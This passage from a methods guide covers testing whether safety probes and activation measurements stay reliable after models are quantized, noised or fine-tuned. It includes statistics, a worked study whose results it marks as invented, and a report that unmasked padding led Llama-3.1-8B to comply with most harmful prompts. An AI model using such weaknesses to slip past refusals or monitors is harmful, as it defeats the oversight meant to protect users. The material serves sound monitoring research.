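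Chat models normally receive prompts inside a template, which adds markers for the speaker's role and sometimes a standard instruction. Raju applied a template wherever the model's tokenizer supplied one. If only the tuned model had a template, its input contained tokens that the base model's input did not. Raju averaged the activations over all tokens except padding, so the average included the template's tokens. For a prompt as short as "The Earth orbits around the Sun," the template's tokens could outnumber the words of the prompt.

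The results for Llama-3.2-3B are consistent with such an effect. Its RDM drift of 33.1% is equivalent to noise at about 0.19, while its CKA drift (6.3%) and Procrustes drift (13.8%) correspond to 0.09 and 0.10. CKA and centred Procrustes distance largely ignore a shift common to all prompts, while the RDM score can respond strongly to one. A template could cause a common shift because it adds the same tokens to every prompt, but so could training. Giving both models identical tokens would remove the ambiguity, and running the base model with and without the template would measure the template's effect directly.

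One pair doesn't involve instruction tuning: Pythia-1B and a second Pythia-1B that its developers trained separately on deduplicated data. The RDM drift between them is 10.6%, close to the 10.9% between Qwen2-0.5B and its instruction-tuned version. A drift of about 10% can therefore arise between two separate training runs and isn't specific to instruction tuning. CKA drift in the Pythia pair is only 3.5%, a third of the RDM drift, so a large gap between the two scores can also occur without a chat template. Leaving this pair out would hardly change the averages.

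The Procrustes column appears to contain an artefact of the analysis. Procrustes drift is lower than CKA drift in all 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion parameters and higher in all 12 larger pairs.

| Pair | CKA drift | Procrustes drift | Procrustes drift, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Instruct | 6.7% | 4.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Instruct | 6.3% | 13.8% | – |
| BLOOM-1.1B and BLOOMZ | 8.6% | 5.8% | 17.0% |
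| Qwen2-7B and Instruct | 8.6% | 17.5% | – |

The two Llama pairs have almost the same CKA drift and similar RDM drift (34.9% and 33.1%), but Procrustes drift more than triples from the smaller pair to the larger. A change of formula would explain this better than a sudden change in how larger models respond to training. Raju's appendix defines the drift as 1 − *s*, where *s* is the similarity after the best rotation. For two tables of activations scaled to length one, the distance left after that rotation is √(2(1 − *s*)), and half of that is √((1 − *s*)/2). If the smaller pairs use 1 − *s* and the larger ones use the halved distance, converting the smaller pairs' values to the halved distance makes them consistent with the larger pairs' values, as the last column shows. This is an inference from the numbers, and only Raju's code could confirm it.

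The noise results grow in proportion to the noise level, as the halved distance would. If they also use the halved distance, the full residuals are twice the published values. The sentence-embedding models would then follow the simple quadratic rule for correlation-like scores quite closely and need no special explanation. The noise equivalents above would not change, provided that Raju used the same formula for the noise, quantization and LoRA tables.

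### Padding as a placebo

In medicine, a placebo shows how much patients change without the active ingredient. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt lengthened with padding as a placebo for prompt changes. The study kept the weights of Gemma-2-2B-it fixed and adapted the model to label toxic comments by rewriting the instruction, adding learned vectors to the input, or supplying learned vectors to every attention layer. All three methods improved the labels, while the padding made performance worse.

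Several measurements nevertheless looked similar under padding and the useful adaptations. At layer 6, a shift common to all prompts accounted for 95% of the squared length of the change in activations under padding, and for 96% to 98% under the adaptations. At layer 18, the rest of the change had an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions it spread across) of 500 under padding and 476 to 573 under the adaptations.

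Aleksandrov and colleagues trained probes on activations from the original prompt. The probes scored 0.77 to 0.83 there, on a measure of label accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Without retraining, they scored only 0.16 to 0.73 on the adapted prompts, and retraining restored the scores to between 0.74 and 0.80. The placebo, which only padded the prompt, degraded the frozen probes in a similar way. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that adaptation moved the direction that encodes toxicity, since a longer context may be enough to break a frozen probe.

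Aleksandrov and colleagues then tested which part of the change affected the output. The average shift makes up most of the drift in early layers, but adding it to the original activations recovered only about 2% of the improvement, no more than a random direction of equal length did. Copying each prompt's own difference at layer 20 from one adapted version to another closed 83% to 92% of the gap between their next-token predictions.

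Padding can also enter an experiment by accident. Software processes prompts in batches and pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest. A mask normally keeps the padding out of the calculation, but if the researcher omits the mask, the model treats the padding as text.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) imitated this error in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* by placing up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before each prompt. They tested ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The activations moved most in the two Llama-2 models, Qwen-1.8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and much less in the Gemma models. The direction associated with refusing harmful requests moved in a similar pattern.

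Llama-3.1-8B refused most harmful prompts with fewer than 32 padding tokens but complied with 77.5% of them at 128. In a perturbation study, omitting the mask could create false drift even if the researcher omitted it for both models. The amount of padding depends on the longest prompt in a batch, so grouping the prompts differently would change the activations. Processing some prompts one at a time, without padding, would reveal the error.

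### Batch size and number format

Batching can change activations slightly even when the masking is correct, because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition affects the result. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that software may split long sums differently depending on the batch, so the same prompt can get slightly different activations.

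*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) isolates this effect in Qwen3-4B with 225 multiple-choice questions. Changing the batch size from one to eight moved the scores of the answer options by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75. The model's answer changed on five or six questions, depending on how the experiment selected the answer. A check on 11 questions found no difference between two identical runs with batches of eight. Measuring this kind of noise therefore requires changing the batch size rather than repeating the same run.

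The number format affects how large the noise is. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the most likely token varied about 5 to 11 times as much across batch sizes in bfloat16 as in float16, another 16-bit format. We would expect roughly this difference, because float16 stores three more bits of precision, which makes its rounding steps eight times finer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of maths problems, the typical standard deviation was 0.0043 in bfloat16 and 0.0007 in float16. But float16 has a much smaller range, and very large activations can exceed its maximum of 65,504.

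These effects are probably minor for most probes that read prompts. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that batch size mostly doesn't change activations at prompt positions, in agreement with earlier work by Khatri and Chan. Generated text is riskier because one changed token alters the input for everything that follows. Two runs may then produce different sentences, and the difference between their activations will partly reflect the different words. Feeding both models the same text avoids this.

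Numerical noise matters most when the perturbation is very small. The drift measured with Raju's smallest random adapter was unexpectedly large, and part of it may come from 16-bit arithmetic. Running the original model at two batch sizes, and again in 32-bit arithmetic, would show how much drift appears without any adapter.

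## Designing a study and analysing its results

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the harmfulness probe in Gemma-2-2B-it still works after someone compresses or fine-tunes the model. The example below covers such a study from design to conclusion. Its results are invented, but their sizes are plausible given the published work.

### What to fix before the first run

The researcher first states the claim in one sentence: a linear probe fitted to the residual stream after layer 12, at the last token of the prompt, still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones when applied unchanged to the altered model. Because the claim specifies an unchanged probe, the researcher can't later count a successful refit as support for it.

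The next step is to choose the largest tolerable change. In this study, the probe passes only if its AUC changes by less than 0.02 in either direction. The original AUC is 0.947, so a loss of 0.02 would raise the share of harmful–benign pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order from 5.3% to 7.3%. The probe must also flag fewer than 2% of benign prompts on the altered model, using the same threshold that flags 1% on the original.

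Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin at the smallest effect that would matter. If there is no basis for choosing that effect, he suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. However, this gives smaller studies wider margins, which makes the test easier to pass. It is better to base the margin on a known effect. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov tested whether two steering methods were equivalent, with a margin of 10% for toxicity. The developers of one method had reported a 21% advantage over a different baseline, so passing the test ruled out an advantage of even half that size.

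The researcher should write these limits down in advance because the conclusion can depend on them. In Duan's study, for example, the survival rate of SAE features depended on the limits used. Makarov set the margins before the run but did not register them, so readers have to trust that they were set in advance. Bhandari and Wade registered their plan and published a dated list of later changes.

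The number of prompts follows from the margin. With 1,000 harmful and 2,000 benign test prompts, the standard error of an AUC near 0.95 is about 0.005. Both models read the same prompts, so much of the error cancels in the difference:

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* · SE₁ · SE₂,

where *r* is the correlation between the errors of the two AUCs. If *r* is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.003, compared with 0.007 for separate sets of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons of this kind whenever two models answer the same questions. With only 150 prompts per class, roughly the size of Duan's harmfulness test set, the standard error would be about 0.009. The study would then confirm the stability of a perfectly stable probe less than half the time.

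### Choosing the perturbations

| Perturbation | Levels | Altered models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, relative to each tensor's standard deviation | 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% | 100 (20 draws per level) |
| Quantization | INT8, NF4, plain 4-bit rounding | 3 |
| Trained rank-16 adapters | Eight different training datasets | 8 |
| Random rank-16 adapters | Each matches one trained adapter's norm in every matrix | 8 |

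The noise levels range from a change too small to matter to one that should break the model. All 119 models receive the same 3,000 test prompts as identical token sequences, with the same chat template, token position and batch size. The number format also stays the same unless a quantizer requires a different one.

The researcher trains five probes on separate samples of prompts and averages their results, so each altered model contributes one number.

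### Null runs and the noise sweep

The researcher does the null runs first because they may reveal a faulty pipeline, and decides to stop if any of them changes the AUC by more than 0.005. In the invented results, an identical rerun changes nothing, a different batch size changes the AUC by 0.0002 and a different number format changes it by 0.0008. The largest change is below 0.005 and is only 4% of the margin, so the study can continue. The five probes have AUCs between 0.943 and 0.951 on the original model, which shows how much the AUC depends on the choice of training prompts.

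A study also needs a change that its measure ought to detect. Bhandari and Wade had planned to use MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to measure the side effects of steering, but scores stayed flat at every steering strength. They steered only the last token, and each MMLU answer comes from a single pass through the model, so the steering acted just once per question. When they steered every position as a check, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. Without this check, they could have taken the flat scores as evidence that steering was harmless. In the worked study, 40% noise is the change that the measure ought to detect.

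| Noise (invented results) | Median change in AUC | Draws with AUC loss over 0.02 | Draws with over 2% false positives | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| 5% | −0.002 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3% |
| 10% | −0.008 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 16% |
| 20% | −0.034 | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 55% |
| 40% | −0.210 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | Over 1,000% |

The probe's ranking mostly holds with up to 10% noise but fails at 20%, when the model itself predicts text much worse. The threshold fails more easily, in eight of 20 draws at 10% noise.

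For counts this small, the Wilson interval is a better choice than the textbook (Wald) interval. The Wald interval for a proportion *p* from *n* draws is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 0 failures in 20, its width is zero, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval, which in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data, is 0% to 16% for the same result and 22% to 61% for eight failures in 20. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found in simulations that Wald intervals were among the least accurate and that Wilson intervals did better.

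### Why a non-significant difference does not show stability

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true change were zero. If the result is not significant, the change may be negligible, or the study may be too small to detect it. *Replication of null results* points out that even a study with 80% power misses the effect it was designed to detect one time in five.

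If quantization lowers the AUC by 0.02, a study with 150 prompts per class could easily fail to detect the loss. Treating the two AUCs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.020 for their difference, so a significance test would miss the loss 83% of the time. Counting "no significant difference" as stability would therefore make probes look most stable in the studies with the least statistical power.

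The same problem can affect larger studies. In Makarov's comparison of transferred and refitted steering maps, transfer to the NF4 model never increased toxicity significantly after correction for multiple tests. However, the 95% intervals include increases of up to 14% of the toxicity that remains under the simple steering vector, so the two kinds of map would probably not count as equivalent by the 10% margin Makarov used to compare methods.

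### The two one-sided tests procedure

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher starts by assuming that the change is too large and looks for evidence against this. If *d* is the measured difference, SE its standard error and δ the margin, the two tests use

(*d* + δ)/SE and (*d* − δ)/SE.

The first test statistic must exceed 1.645 to rule out a change of −δ or lower at the 5% level, and the second must be below −1.645 to rule out a change of +δ or higher. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error. Halsey (2025) stresses in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that an interval containing both zero and a margin is inconclusive and that more data are needed.

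The pooled steering results of Bhandari and Wade, with their margin of δ = 0.03, illustrate the two tests. A negative difference means that steering reduces accuracy less after quantization than before. The standard errors below are calculated from the published intervals.

| | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference *d* | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| 90% interval | −0.026 to +0.007 | −0.067 to +0.033 |
| Standard error (calculated) | 0.010 | 0.030 |
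| (*d* + 0.03)/SE | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| (*d* − 0.03)/SE | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Verdict | Equivalent | Inconclusive |

Neither difference is statistically significant, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished the two. The equivalence test does, because the NF4 interval extends past the equivalence margin on both sides.

The INT8 verdict is less secure than it appears from the published interval. That interval can be reproduced from the three models' separate results with a normal distribution, which treats the standard error as known exactly. With only three models, a *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom would be more cautious. It raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 2.92 and widens the interval to roughly −0.04 to +0.02, which crosses the margin. This recalculation is not in the paper, although Bhandari and Wade use a *t* distribution when they combine runs within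 a model. None of the three models shows equivalence on its own. Bhandari and Wade expected this from their power analysis, so they planned to pool 12 combinations of model and behaviour.

Another problem with the NF4 average is that the difference varied between models. It was +0.014 for Qwen, +0.012 for Llama and −0.080 for Mistral, whose accuracy had already collapsed without steering. The plan allowed a confirmatory pooled result only if differences between models accounted for less than 50% of the variation, and here they accounted for 81%.

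### The verdict on the harmfulness probe

For the eight adapter pairs, the invented changes in AUC are as follows.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | −0.021 | −0.048 | −0.035 | −0.062 | −0.029 | −0.055 | −0.018 | −0.044 | −0.039 |
| Random | −0.002 | −0.006 | −0.001 | −0.011 | −0.004 | −0.007 | +0.003 | −0.004 | −0.004 |

The trained values have a standard deviation of 0.0159, so the standard error of their mean is 0.0159/√8 = 0.0056. With eight adapters there are seven degrees of freedom, and the critical value is 1.895. The 90% interval is therefore

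−0.039 ± 1.895 × 0.0056 = −0.050 to −0.028.

The same calculation gives the interval for the random adapters. Each quantizer produces only one altered model, so its interval comes from resampling the prompts.

| Perturbation (invented results) | Change in AUC | 90% interval | Verdict with a margin of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | −0.001 | −0.004 to +0.002 | Equivalent |
| NF4 | −0.006 | −0.011 to −0.001 | Equivalent |
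| Plain 4-bit rounding | −0.024 | −0.031 to −0.017 | Inconclusive |
| Random adapters | −0.004 | −0.007 to −0.001 | Equivalent |
| Trained adapters | −0.039 | −0.050 to −0.028 | Change too large |

The interval for NF4 excludes zero, so NF4 changes the AUC, but by less than the margin set in advance for a change that matters. Plain 4-bit rounding probably changes the AUC by more than that margin, but the data are inconclusive.

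All eight adapters use the same test prompts, and the interval for their mean doesn't fully account for this. Adding a prompt error of 0.003 to the standard error would widen the interval only to about −0.051 to −0.027, so the conclusion would not change.

The difference between the trained and random adapters averages −0.035, with a 90% interval of −0.043 to −0.027. Since each pair has the same norm, the size of the weight change can't explain the damage. New probes fitted on the fine-tuned models reach an average AUC of 0.942, recovering 87% of the loss, so most of the information is still linearly readable.

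The threshold needs to be judged separately. Under INT8, the frozen probe flags 22 of 2,000 benign prompts (1.1%), and the 90% Wilson interval of 0.8% to 1.6% is below the 2% limit. Under NF4, it flags 34 (1.7%), with an interval of 1.3% to 2.2%. The NF4 result is inconclusive because the interval includes the limit, and resolving it would take about 6,000 benign prompts if the rate stayed at 1.7%.

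An operator could therefore keep both the probe and its threshold under INT8. Under NF4, the probe still ranks prompts well enough, but the threshold needs more testing. After fine-tuning, the operator should fit a new probe.

These verdicts apply to one perturbation at a time. A claim that the probe survives every perturbation needs no correction for multiple tests, because all the tests must pass. Makarov notes this for the eight tests in *One Vector or Many?*. A claim that the probe survives at least one perturbation does need a correction, because each extra test adds another chance of a false pass.

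### Why 720 cells are not 720 observations

The worked study has 40 AUC changes, one for each combination of five probes and eight trained adapters. Treating them as independent would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be, because an adapter that disrupts the probes' common direction will probably make all five fail.

Duan's benchmark has the same structure on a larger scale. The frozen probes had big drops in 43.3% of 720 LoRA cells, with a reported 95% interval of 39.8% to 47.0%, or about 4 points either side. But the cells fall into 24 groups (two models × four monitors × three adapters), each with 30 combinations of layer and probe sample. The usual correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes, is the design effect:

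design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the group size and ρ the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0.5, this is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, and the effective number of cells is 720/15.5, or about 46. The 95% interval becomes

43.3% ± 1.96 × √(0.433 × 0.567/46) = 43.3% ± 14 points.

| Assumed correlation ρ | Effective number of cells | 95% interval, either side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 4 points |
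| 0.2 | 106 | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 46 | 14 points |
| 0.8 | 30 | 18 points |
| 1 | 24 | 20 points |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but a correlation near zero is implausible. Across all the adapter updates, big-drop rates ranged from about 10% for refusal-compliance to about 84% for privacy. Differences between monitors alone account for roughly 30% of the variance, which suggests a ρ of at least about 0.3. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found higher correlations in another setting. Repeated ratings by language models had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ones.

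The design effect is only a first approximation. Anglin shows that an accurate interval must also use fewer degrees of freedom, which widens it from 14 points to about 15. A researcher with the individual cell results can calculate clustered standard errors from them without assuming a value for ρ. When Miller did this for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled.

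Even the 24 groups are not independent, because they come from six trained adapters, three for each model, and every adapter appears in four groups. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models, which is two. Suppose their big-drop rates were 40% and 46%. The mean would be 43% with a standard error of 3 points, but with one degree of freedom the critical t value is 12.7, so the 95% confidence interval would run from 5% to 81%.

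Duan trained predictors to rank cells by how much their AUC would fall, using only information available before the update, and required them to beat simple averages by 0.05 in rank correlation. The predictors met this threshold for unseen updates, monitors and families of updates, but beat the averages by only 0.026 for an unseen model.

### What others need to repeat the test

| Part of the study | What the report should state |
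|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, software versions and hardware |
| Inputs | Prompts as token sequences, chat template, padding, batch size and number format |
| Instrument | Layer, token position, training data, settings, seeds and score on the original model |
| Noise | Tensors altered, scale, whether each draw is fixed, and seeds |
| Quantization | Method, bits, group size, calibration text, and whether the activations are rounded too |
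| Adapters | Training data, rank, scaling, training steps and the norm of each update |
| Analysis | Margins and the date they were set, formulas for all scores, and every departure from the plan |
| Results | One value per altered model, the number of independent groups, and all failed runs |

Missing details can make a result impossible to compare, as the unstated noise scale does for Raju's sweep.

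Saving raw results also matters, because errors may be found later. Bhandari and Wade found that their software had failed to read some correct GSM8K answers. They had saved every generated text, so they could rescore them all without rerunning the models. Rescoring changed 1,644 scores and brought back a Llama run that the faulty scores would have excluded. The equivalent in a probe study is to save each probe's score for every prompt. For the worked study, that is about 1.8 million numbers, which fit in a few megabytes. Anyone can use them to recalculate the AUCs or try another threshold.

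### From small models to larger ones

A result from a small model can disprove a universal claim. If the harmfulness probe fails after fine-tuning in a 2-billion-parameter model, then such probes do not always survive fine-tuning. Small models also work for testing methods, because omitting a padding mask or choosing a bad margin causes the same kind of error at any model size.

Failure rates and safe noise levels are much less likely to carry over from small models to larger ones. Larger Qwen3 models kept more of their benchmark accuracy under 4-bit GPTQ, which suggests that results from small models overstate the damage in larger ones. But in Duan's SAE results, fewer features survived 6-bit rounding in Gemma-2-2B than in the much smaller Pythia-70M. The two models also differ in family, training data, SAE and relative depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

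A better design would use one model family at four or five sizes, with the same prompts, relative depth and relative perturbation size. If the AUC loss under NF4 shrank steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the researcher could predict the loss at 32 billion, publish the prediction and then test it. A successful prediction would justify some confidence about slightly larger models of that family, but it would be weak evidence about a commercial system many times larger, whose architecture and training may also differ. That system's operator can run a frozen probe on it directly, before and after an update.
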